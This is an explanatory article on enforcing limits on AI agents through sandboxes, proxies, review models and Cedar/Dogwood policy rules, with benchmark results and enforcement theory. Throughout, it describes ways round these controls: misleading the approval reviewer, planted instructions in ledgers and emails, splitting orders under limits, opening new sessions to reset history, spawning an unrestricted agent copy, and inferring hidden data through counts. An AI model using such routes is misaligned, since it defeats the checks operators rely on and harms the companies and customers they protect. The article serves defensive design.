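OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its human and automated testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this class to offer deterministic guarantees, and say that Auto-review trades determinism for expressivity. A model can consider, with some errors, whether the user meant to ask for something, which is hard to do with a fixed rule.

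The other limit concerns the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed. Auto-review does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden aims could act there or write an innocent-looking request to act outside it. They recommend separate monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI now combines the sandbox and Auto-review with trusted control services, agent identities and monitoring.

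Even without hidden aims, an agent can do damage inside the sandbox. It can delete a day's uncommitted work, although the read-only .git folder protects committed work. It can also write a faulty function that reaches the finished product unnoticed and runs there with the product's access to customer data.

### OpenShell puts the harness inside the boundary

Codex's harness starts the sandbox around the commands it runs, so the harness itself stays outside. Other coding agents work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while file tools, outside tool servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) run outside it. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of running a tool server inside Codex's sandbox, but the user has to set this up. *External sandboxes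 for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) offers prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows.

NVIDIA goes further in *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, arguing that a security boundary must exist before the agent does. An orchestrating program calls OpenShell to create a runtime and apply a policy. The harness starts only after that, inside the runtime, as do its plugins, tool servers and scripts. NVIDIA contrasts this with a sandbox that the harness can call once it is running, which an agent might not use.

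The same principle applies when an agent starts other agents. OpenShell gives each of them a child runtime with a limit on its authority, and the orchestrator runs under its own policy. This prevents an agent from launching an unrestricted copy of itself, as the OpenAI employee's rule let Codex do.

OpenShell fixes its limits on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, so an operator must destroy the sandbox and build another to change them. The agent can open only the paths that the policy lists, which is stricter than Codex's approach to reading. The network rules can change while the agent runs. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy refuses every outgoing connection unless a rule matches the host, the port and the calling program. A company can therefore let git contact its code server while blocking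 a Python script from doing the same. A program can't bypass the proxy by ignoring the proxy settings, because the sandbox's private network leads only to the proxy.

OpenShell also keeps credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent queries a language model, for example, the gateway adds the provider's key after the request leaves the sandbox. As with the shop's payment key, this protects the key only against theft.

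NVIDIA's most demanding rule is that an anomaly score, or any similar estimate of risk, may tighten an agent's limits but must never grant additional access. Auto-review does not satisfy this rule, because a model's judgement that a request is safe lets the command run outside the sandbox. The reviewer only replaces a person who would have had the same power, as OpenAI could point out, but its judgement, unlike the person's, is a statistical estimate that an attacker can test with thousands of variations of a request. Under NVIDIA's rule, an attacker who deceives the risk model gains no new access, but a person or a fixed policy has to decide cases like OpenAI's 720 requests.

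In OpenShell, a person makes that decision. The proxy blocks an unlisted address and shows the request to an operator. An approval widens the policy for as long as the sandbox exists, so a hasty one can have longer-lasting consequences than a single approval in Codex.

Some of OpenShell's defaults are weaker than its principles. NVIDIA documents three that matter here:

- Unless the policy names a protocol for an address, the proxy checks only the host, port and program. After that, the agent can send anything through the connection.
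- When the proxy does inspect individual requests, it starts in a mode that records violations and forwards the traffic anyway. NVIDIA recommends this for learning what the agent needs, followed by a switch to blocking.
- On Linux kernels older than version 5.13, which lack the necessary feature, the sandbox starts without its kernel-level file restrictions and issues a warning. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start.

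So a company could install OpenShell and have much less protection than it believes. NVIDIA claims that an agent cannot choose whether to comply with the approved policy, but acknowledges that the policy may be wrong.

In October, NVIDIA (2026) published a reference architecture, a template for running OpenShell across a large company. Pogorelec's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes it as a combination of hardware and software for monitoring and controlling agents. Bosch's *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (2026) had reported in September that the hardware monitors the agents independently of the software that contains them. That should help if an agent takes over the machine it runs on. But the French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique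 « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026), judged that the cost of the system and the effort of managing it currently look substantial.

### Can a harness carry a guarantee?

NVIDIA moved the harness inside the boundary because it does not trust harnesses to enforce security. The harness may guide the agent, but the environment below it has final authority. Users can replace core parts of some harnesses with plugins, and NVIDIA argues that software built to be modified cannot reliably protect its own controls from modification. It also argues that safety logic in a harness contains assumptions about how models behave, which go out of date as models improve.

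Cloudflare, a network and security company, divides enforcement differently. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock agrees that prompts enforce nothing ("A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary"), but he places enforcement in both the harness and the network because they have access to different information. The harness handles the tool call itself, so it can distinguish reading a record from updating it and can check the arguments. The network usually reveals only where a connection is going, unless a trusted proxy decrypts the traffic.

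His example is an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. Before the agent starts, the system limits what it may do for the next ten minutes. It may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support service about certain exceptions, and post one summary to the finance channel. The agent's access token works only with a key that the harness holds, and the model never receives that key or a general tool for sending messages.

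The agent fetches the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The harness withholds the report from the model and removes the agent's access to the processor and its support service. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because it can only remove capabilities during a task. The harness releases the report only after every enforcement point confirms the new limits.

One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to obey, the harness blocks the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same place. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and numerical totals in a fixed format that doesn't allow free text.

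Despite their different slogans, both companies want the decision made outside the model, credentials kept short-lived, and authority reduced when risk rises. They disagree on whether the harness belongs to the trusted part of the system. The answer depends largely on who can change the harness. The shop's support agent has no tool that could alter its harness, so a check in the harness can be reliable. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may have access to the harness's files and plugins, and NVIDIA's objection is strong in that case.

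Silverlock's safeguard against a faulty harness is that the network's rules should still apply to its requests. The network is a second barrier, but a coarser one than the harness. It works against the planted instruction, since it also blocks the support service, but less well for the finance channel, which it has to keep open for the summary. Someone who controlled the harness would hold the key to the access token and might be able to post the ledgers to that channel as ordinary text, unless a trusted proxy also checked the message's format.

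NVIDIA's position also has a drawback, because the lower layers know less about the user's purpose. NVIDIA partly addresses this by asking that the system performing an important action also check it, as Railway could have done for PocketOS. But a company can't always install its own rules in the outside services it relies on. It would be sensible to put the limits that must still hold if the harness is compromised below the harness, and to use the harness for finer checks that need the details of the call.

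Silverlock's model assumes that each task acts with one fixed authority, which leaves open how an agent can safely serve a team whose members have different permissions. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures that Bob is not, an answer drawn from Alice's documents can leak them to Bob. Silverlock knows of no widely used system that prevents this end to end.

### Harm through a tool the task needs

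Neither design can prevent misuse of a tool by blocking it if the task requires that tool. NVIDIA lists this among the common gaps in agent security, because a permitted service can move data or cause other unintended effects. It also warns in its OpenShell documentation that every permitted address could be used to leak data. Silverlock likewise accepts that his design cannot prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

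Inspecting requests in more detail helps in some cases. OpenShell's proxy can read a web request's method and path, and for GraphQL, which puts the operation in the request body, it can read the operation's name. A rule based on that name could let an agent add a domain at Railway but refuse "volumeDelete".

The kettle refund is harder because the correct request and the wrong one come from the same program, go to the same address, and use the same method and path. They differ only in the amount and account. Silverlock could remove free text from the finance summary because a summary needs only numbers, but the shop can't fix the amount and account in advance because they change with every customer. A check has to read both values and compare them with the order.

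## A rule on every call: Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon's AgentCore Policy checks the details of each tool call against written rules. The checks happen at AgentCore Gateway, a server that AWS customers can place between their agents and the agents' tools. AWS made the policy feature generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The rules sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without changing the agent. Like any gateway, AgentCore Gateway can check only the calls that pass through it.

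### One refund through the gateway

AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund of $450, by coincidence the same amount as in the kettle example. The agent calls a refund tool with an order number and an amount. With the call comes a token, a signed record from the login service that identifies the requester and lists details such as a username and a role. The gateway holds the call and combines it with the token into a request with four parts:

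- The principal is the party making the request, here "user-123". The gateway attaches the token's other details to it as tags.
- The action is the tool, here the one that processes refunds.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context contains the arguments of the call, here order 12345 and the amount 450.

The policy engine, which stores the rules, then evaluates the request. In this example, one rule permits refunds when the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500. Both conditions hold, so the gateway forwards the call to the refund tool. If the amount were $600, no rule would permit the call and the tool would not run. The engine logs its decision either way. Like OpenShell's proxy, it can also log decisions without blocking calls, which lets a team test new rules.

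### How Cedar reaches a verdict

The rules are in Cedar, and each one either permits or forbids something. It names a principal, an action and a resource, and can add conditions with "when" and exceptions with "unless". For a request r, the verdict is:

allow(r) ⇔ at least one permit rule matches r, and no forbid rule matches r

Cedar therefore denies by default. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that an engine with no rules refuses every call. If the shop adds a tool for closing customer accounts and nobody writes a rule for it, the agent can't use it. A forbid rule overrides every permit, so a security team can set a limit that other teams can't undo by adding permits.

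The order of the rules makes no difference, because Cedar considers every relevant rule and no rule can change anything that another rule reads. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so moving a line can let through traffic that should be blocked. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024) that the language also has no general loops, so an evaluation always finishes, and that its decisions are deterministic. Speed is useful because the check delays every call. In their tests, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source systems for access rules.

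According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error during evaluation. This is safe for a permit rule, because ignoring it can only remove a permission. But if a forbid rule produces an error, for instance by reading a field missing from the call, Cedar can let through a call that the rule was meant to block. AWS tries to catch such mistakes beforehand by checking each new rule against a schema, which lists the available tools and the types of their arguments. In an example from AWS's *Policy create and update*, the engine rejects a rule because it names a tool that doesn't exist.

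### Three orders and one discount rule

AWS illustrates Cedar with a rule for bulk discounts. It permits the discount when

tier = Platinum and quantity ≥ 50, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products.

If this is the shop's only rule about discounts, three orders for 60 kettles come out as follows:

| Customer's tier | Product type | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | Standard | Allow | Both conditions hold and the exception does not apply |
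| Gold | Standard | Deny | The customer is not Platinum |
| Platinum | Limited edition | Deny | The exception applies |

In both refusals the rule doesn't match, and Cedar denies the call because no other rule permits it. The exception applies only to this permit. If the marketing team later added a permit for every Platinum order above 500 units, a limited-edition Platinum order of that size would get the discount, even though the original rule excludes it. To exclude limited editions regardless of other permits, the shop would have to write a separate forbid rule.

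### Facts from the token and claims from the model

The customer's tier comes from the token, which the login service has signed, so the model can't promote a Gold customer to Platinum even if a planted instruction tells it to. This works only if the token describes the customer. The token in the refund example names "refund-agent", so it wouldn't reliably establish the customer's tier.

The model supplies the quantity and product types when it writes the call. AWS says the rule will deterministically reject unexpected arguments, which is true of values outside the limits, but a false value within the limits passes. Suppose a Platinum customer has ordered six limited-edition kettles, and the model requests the discount for 60 standard ones. The rule allows the call. If the discount tool creates a new order from the model's values, the customer gets 60 standard kettles and someone will notice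 the error. If the tool looks up the existing order and uses the model's values only for the check, the discount goes to the six limited-edition kettles.

The guarantee therefore covers the call as the model wrote it. The discount tool will never run for a customer whose token lacks the Platinum tier, or with a stated quantity below 50, but the guarantee does not cover whether the stated quantity is correct.

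Another of AWS's examples has the same gap. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and AWS says any such refund will be denied. The current time comes from the system, but the rule takes the order date from the call's arguments, so a model that accepts a customer's wrong date, or invents one, can get an old order refunded.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) treat every argument an agent writes as untrusted. They work at Redpanda, a data company that has built its own Cedar-based check for agents. In their design, trusted software identifies the agent and supplies any outside facts a rule needs.

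An AgentCore customer can do something similar by having the gateway run the customer's own code before the Cedar check. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes using that code to add information to the request. The shop's code could look up order 12345 and replace the model's date with the recorded one. It could also compare the receiving account with the card that paid for the kettles, which Cedar can't do alone because the card number is in the shop's database. The shop then has to trust the lookup code as well as the rules, because a mistake in that code would give a correct rule the wrong facts.

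### Testing a rule against every possible request

A company with hundreds of rules needs to know what they do together. Developers usually test access rules with sample requests, such as whether Alice can open a certain file. Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool from AWS, checks the rules against all possible requests at once. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains that the tool translates the rules into a mathematical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. AWS has used the proof checker Lean to prove that the translation is correct.

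In one of AWS's examples, a rule is supposed to permit refunds of up to $1,000 for Gold and Platinum customers. The author has joined the two tiers with "and", so the rule requires

tier = Gold and tier = Platinum.

A customer has only one tier, so no request can satisfy this. The solver proves that the rule never permits anything, and the author can change "and" to "or". Without the analysis, the author would probably learn of the mistake when customers complained about refused refunds.

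The second example is more dangerous because the mistake loosens the rules. The old rule permits the bulk discount for at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited edition. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only when the order includes a limited edition and the quantity exceeds 200. The longer exception looks stricter. If L means that the order includes a limited edition and q is the quantity, the two versions are:

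old: q ≥ 50 and not L

new: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

The tool compares the two versions by looking for a request that one allows and the other refuses. The old rule refuses an order for 73 limited-edition items because L is true, while the new one allows it because 73 is below 200. The old rule allows no request that the new one refuses, so the tool labels the new version "more permissive". An administrator can then ask whether anyone meant to discount limited editions.

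A person has to judge whether a rule matches what the organization intended. As Millstone and colleagues put it, "static checks find bad rules, not organizational intent." AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example. It states the limit as "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The rule is consistent and useful, and nothing in it shows that its author wanted something slightly different. A company can also ignore the tool's warnings, because AWS offers a setting that accepts a new rule despite any findings.

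### Hidden tools and rules drafted from plain language

The gateway uses the same rules to decide which tools to show an agent. When the agent requests a list of tools, its identity is available but the arguments of any future call are not, so the gateway evaluates the rules with the arguments left open. It omits a tool only if the rules would deny every possible call to it. The shop's agent would still see the refund tool, since some refunds are allowed, but it would not see a tool for closing accounts if no rule permits the agent to use it.

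A planted email could tell a model the name of a hidden tool. AWS therefore goes too far when it claims that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk because a model cannot try to use a tool it doesn't know about. Millstone and colleagues consider hiding insufficient because of such cases, and want a check wherever a tool remains callable. AgentCore also checks the call and would still refuse a model that learned the name, so hiding mainly saves the agent from attempts that would fail.

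An administrator can also describe a rule in ordinary English and have a language model write the Cedar version. AgentCore checks the draft against the schema and then runs Cedar Analysis, which looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors to write a new draft. AWS says this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

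In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) built a similar loop and added a step in which a second language model judges whether the draft matches the meaning of the original text. They tried it on an 88-rule policy for an assistant that handles medical records. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had generated that policy for *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, mostly with language models, and then programmed 23 of the rules by hand.

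Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs against their Cedar rules, some of which a model had transcribed from the hand-written software. With Hong's 23 rules already in force, the assistant tried to change a record in 86 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks. The new rules blocked 85 of those 86 runs. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy, but rules that stop nearly every change may also be too strict to use. They didn't measure whether the assistant could still do its job, and a replay can't show whether it would have corrected itself after a refusal. They warn that developers tend to switch the protection off entirely when generated rules are too narrow.

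### What the rules did to task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that rules on every call helped agents finish their work, contrary to the usual objection that such rules stop them. They tested this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer service for an airline and a second model plays the customer. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and judges each run by the final state of the airline's database.

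The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. An agent can therefore cancel a non-cancellable booking, receive no error and report success. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

Reddy and colleagues added four gates, small programs that run before any change to the database. A gate receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current contents of the database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate checks whether a booking can be cancelled. The other three check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. After a rejection, the tool does not run, and the agent can try something else.

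| Agent and measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, successful runs (250 per condition) | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repetition (750 per condition) | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, successful runs (250 per condition) | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for GPT-4o mini held up in a repeat with three times as many runs. The gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain because the team did not repeat that test, and it could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. Current models are well ahead of both and probably break fewer rules.

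Success rose because the benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure. Blocking the change keeps the database correct, and the explanation for the rejection can help the agent find a permitted solution. On the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block. They did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. They wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

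The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. Because it was deterministic, it would repeat those mistakes until someone examined the log. Rejections also didn't always help the agent. In one task, the same gate kept blocking GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts.

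In one task, a customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate looked up the booking in the database instead of relying on the customer's claim. A plain Cedar rule like AWS's 90-day example, which takes the date from the model's call, could have accepted the lie. The experiment therefore supports AgentCore's approach only where a company also gives its rules trustworthy data.

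Gates did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In the benchmark's retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The drop came largely from a bug in one gate and could be due to chance. A shop that can build its refund limits into the refund tool may not need a separate gate for them, but it then has to maintain such limits in every tool.

Hong and colleagues tested rules on the same airline tasks with other models. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36% to 48% and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, but each condition had 50 runs, so both changes could be due to chance. An in-car assistant's success rate improved more clearly, from 59% to 72%. Without the rules, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks, even though their prompts contained the whole policy.

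Millstone and colleagues got a different result when they tested their own system on simulated workplace software. They ran 3,621 trials with four models and counted a security failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In their main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

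The two findings are compatible because they use different definitions of success. The airline benchmark gives no credit for a forbidden cancellation, while the fulfilment rate counts any fulfilled request, permitted or not. When Millstone and colleagues counted only work that was both useful and safe, the rate rose by about 22 points. A company can expect its agents to complete fewer requests if many of them break its rules.

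### Cases that no rule describes

The case for rules on single calls is strong where a company can state what it wants. An auditor can read the rule and check it against the log, and instructions in an email can't make the engine ignore it. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three agent policies and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer canceling a ticket owns it.

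That share is probably higher than most companies would find. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% had no policies with requirements precise enough to verify. The policies that were precise enough all concerned agents with a narrow job and a few tools. Listing the forbidden acts is much harder for a coding agent that can run any command.

The remaining requirements concerned matters such as tone, made-up information and common sense. Under one airline rule, the agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that software could enforce by blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is precise, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not be offered compensation. More generally, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access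 Control for AI Agents* that a rule can express only what its conditions can observe, and that it is correct only if its translation into code preserves the intended restriction.

Denying by default means policy writers don't have to anticipate every dangerous tool, because the gateway refuses any tool without a permit, but they still have to anticipate every dangerous use of the tools they permit. In one of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the system hid a field of email addresses from the agent but still let it filter records by that field. The agent asked how many records contained "@partner", then "yara", then "singh", and received the counts two, one and one. The system allowed each query, but together the answers revealed parts of the hidden addresses.

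Since June 2026, rules can also draw on guardrails, which try to detect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that act on a score for how likely a text is to be an attack. Such a rule is deterministic once it has the score, but the score is an estimate and can be wrong. Under NVIDIA's principle that a risk estimate may tighten limits but never loosen them, a rule could forbid an action because the score is high, but could not permit one only because the score is low.

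Plain Cedar also keeps no record of earlier calls. If the shop permits refunds below $50, an agent could refund $45 on the same order twenty times, and each call would pass.

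## Rules that look back at earlier actions: Amazon's Dogwood

Suppose the kettle shop has a second agent, which orders stock. A manager must approve any order of $1,000 or more, and the agent has a budget of $3,000 a day. The agent tries to order $4,500 worth of kettles, but a check on individual calls blocks the order, so the agent splits it into five orders of $900. The check allows all five because each is below both limits, and the shop ends up $1,500 over budget.

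A rule with a running sum adds the new order to the day's earlier ones and refuses it if the total exceeds $3,000:

| Order | Amount | Rule on single calls | Total including this order | Rule with a running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | Allow | $900 | Allow |
| 2 | $900 | Allow | $1,800 | Allow |
| 3 | $900 | Allow | $2,700 | Allow |
| 4 | $900 | Allow | $3,600 | Deny |
| 5 | $900 | Allow | $3,600 | Deny |

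The total for the fifth order is the same as for the fourth because a refused order doesn't count. If the fifth order had been for $300, the rule would have allowed it.

Cedar can't express this rule because it evaluates one request at a time. In August 2026 Amazon released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and AgentCore Policy supports both.

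### What the engine records

A Dogwood rule works on a log of events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, AgentCore's policy engine records a "request" event, with the call's arguments, when it authorises a call. If the tool succeeds, the engine adds a "response" event that also contains the results. If the engine refuses the call or the tool fails, it records an "error" event. Rules can query this log with four operators:

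| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| formerly within | A matching event occurred during the window | A manager approved this sale in the past hour |
| since within | A starting event occurred during the window, and a condition has held ever since | Nobody has used the approval yet |
| count | The number of matching events in the window | At most three transfers in five minutes |
| sum | The total of a numeric field over those events | At most $3,000 of orders in a day |

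According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter first evaluates the condition on the history. It then passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request, and Cedar makes the decision as usual.

Whoever writes a rule must choose which kind of event it checks, such as requests or responses. In an AWS example recounted by InfoQ, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that sums responses allows all three because none has finished. A rule that sums requests refuses the third, which would bring the total to $6,000. With the second rule, an order the supplier later rejects still uses up part of the budget, but for a spending limit, that is safer than letting the agent overspend.

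### An approval for one particular sale

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that lets an agent sell shares only after someone has approved the sale. Here is the rule piece by piece, with the long tool names shortened:

| Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| `permit (principal, action == "SellShares", resource)` | The call is to the tool that sells shares. Any requester can make it |
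| `when temporal` | The conditions that follow concern earlier events |
| `formerly within 1h` | A matching event occurred in the past hour |
| `"ApproveSale"::response` | That event was a completed call to the approval tool |
| `eventResource: resource` | It concerned the same resource as the sale, which in AgentCore is the gateway |
| `input.stock: context.input.stock` | It named the same stock as the sale |
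| `input.shares: context.input.shares` | It named the same number of shares |
| `output.approved: true` | The answer was yes |

Suppose that at 10:00 a manager approves the sale of 100 shares of a company. At 10:20 the agent can sell 100 shares of that company, but it cannot sell 1,000 shares or sell 100 shares of another company. At 11:05 it cannot sell any shares.

The two lines that compare the stock and the number of shares tie the manager's approval to a specific sale. Without them, the rule would only check that the manager had approved something, so approval to sell 100 shares would also allow a sale of 10,000. The agent writes the actual sale in a later call, after the manager has approved the proposal. In between, it may make a mistake or read a planted instruction, so the rule has to compare the approved proposal with the sale about to run.

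The comparison covers only the fields that the rule names. If the sale tool also accepts a minimum price, the agent could get approval at $50 a share and sell at $30. The rule also lets the agent reuse an approval. The agent could sell 100 shares at 10:20, another 100 at 10:30 and so on until 11:00, because each sale still has a matching approval from the past hour.

AWS's pattern for single-use approvals uses "since within" to require that no transfer has completed since the latest approval. After one transfer completes, the next needs a new approval. But the rule depends on responses, so it has the same weakness as the $5,000 cap. If an agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the engine checks the other, and both pass. Matching on requests wouldn't work, because the engine includes the current request in the history, so the transfer would block itself. A tool that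 marks each approval as used would be more reliable.

AWS warns that "count" counts events rather than distinct people, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy a rule meant to require two approvers. InfoQ reports that the open-source language has an operator for counting distinct values, but AWS's guide to AgentCore mentions only "count" and "sum".

The same kind of matching can stop the wrong kettle refund. In another AWS example, an agent can transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could require that the order number and the receiving account in a refund both match the results of an order lookup. The refund to the account in the email would then fail, because the lookup returned the customer's original card instead. Plain Cedar would need extra code to fetch that card number. If the rule matched only the account, the agent could look up a stranger's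 order and send the money to the stranger's card.

### What happens when a session ends

Dogwood's history in AgentCore covers one session, a series of calls that share an ID. The caller chooses the ID and sends it with every request. The engine rejects a request without an ID, but a new ID starts an empty history. The ordering agent could therefore place each of its five $900 orders in a new session, and the running sum would never exceed $900. AWS states that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller".

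How serious this is depends on who controls the ID. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) notes that agents can't see the rules or touch the stored history. If the shop's harness creates the ID and the model can't change it, a planted instruction can't reset the count. A coding agent that can edit its harness, or call the gateway from a script, might be able to reset it. Even a harness that hasn't been tampered with may open a new session for every email, so twenty emails about one order could produce twenty refunds of $45.

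The share-sale rule requires an approval in the session's history, so it blocks every sale in a new session, where the history is empty. The budget rule can't block an order unless the history contains earlier ones, so a new session can let the agent overspend. If a company can't trust the session ID, rules that require evidence of permission are safer than rules that need a record of earlier actions to block anything.

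Brooker (2026), an Amazon engineer who helped create Dogwood, writes that if a check outside the model enforces a limit of one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose to refunds, whatever prompt injection attackers try. But the check has to remember a refund for as long as the customer can ask for another. A session doesn't last that long, so the company should record refunds in its order database and have the refund tool check it.

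Dogwood also limits every window to 24 hours, so a rule can set a daily budget but not a monthly one. An agent that stays within $3,000 a day can still spend $90,000 in thirty days. The windows slide with the current time instead of starting at midnight, though InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to the clock.

A call that depends on an earlier response must wait until the engine has recorded that response. If the agent requests an approval and the sale at the same time, the engine blocks the sale even if the manager approves it a moment later. Blocking the sale by mistake is safe, but agents often send several calls at once, so developers have to make the harness send dependent calls one after the other.

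When an administrator adds or updates a rule that looks back at earlier actions, AgentCore ends the sessions in progress because their history no longer fits the rules. Suppose the ordering agent has spent $2,700 by noon, and a manager lowers the daily limit to $2,000. The agent then starts a new session with no recorded orders, so it can spend another $2,000.

Dogwood's rules also lack one of Cedar's main advantages. Cedar Analysis can check ordinary rules against every possible request, but it doesn't support conditions on history. AWS says it created a separate language for this reason. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, says NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for its sandboxes partly because it offers a path to rules about history. Amazon has since previewed Greenlight, a service that looks for gaps and conflicts in a company's rules. According to Millward (2026), in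 *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, these include combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action.

### What a check can guarantee in principle

Checks of this kind cannot enforce some rules, however good their language is. The theory goes back to Fred Schneider, who in 2000 studied monitors that watch a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. He described them as security automata, machines that record the current state and change it with each action. For the shop's budget, the state is the amount spent so far. When that amount is $2,700, the automaton has no permitted move for a $900 order, so it stops the order.

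Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and can't be undone afterward. "Never spend more than $3,000" is a safety property because any violation begins with the order that takes total spending over the limit. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not one, because an unconfirmed payment could always be confirmed later.

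Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, adapts this theory to agents. He considers a gate that sees each proposed action and the actions that have already run, and decides before an irreversible action takes effect. To enforce a rule, the gate has to meet two demands. No series of proposals may lead to a violation, and the gate may never block or change an action in a series that complies with the rule. His first theorem is:

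a gate can enforce a rule ⇔ the rule is a safety property, and the gate's records are enough to recognise every acceptable history

The theorem assumes that at least one series of actions satisfies the rule and that the facts the gate consults are always correct. Under these assumptions, a perfect check is possible exactly when each violation happens at an identifiable moment and the check has kept the information needed to recognise it. One direction of the proof is simple, because the gate can follow the history and refuse any action that would make it unacceptable. For the other direction, Ray takes a rule that isn't a safety property. Some endless series of actions breaks such a rule even though the agent could still comply after every step. The gate must allow each step, so it allows the whole violation.

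Ray illustrates this with a payment that needs a later confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to confirm. A deadline wouldn't solve this, because a gate can refuse a tool call but can't prevent a deadline from passing. The practical solution is to require the confirmation before the payment, which Dogwood can do with "formerly within".

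More powerful mechanisms can enforce more rules. An edit automaton, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can hold the payment back and release it once the confirmation arrives. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions arguably gives a company some of this power, because people can cancel a deletion before it becomes irreversible. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can also cause actions. It uses the family of logic on which Dogwood is based, and finds that the actions an enforcer can cause or suppress determine which rules it can enforce.

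Another of Ray's theorems concerns the analysis that Dogwood's rules lack. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down, and rules can test whether a counter is zero, no program can decide for every set of rules whether the rules ever forbid anything. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a program that could decide this could also decide whether any given program ever stops. That is the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

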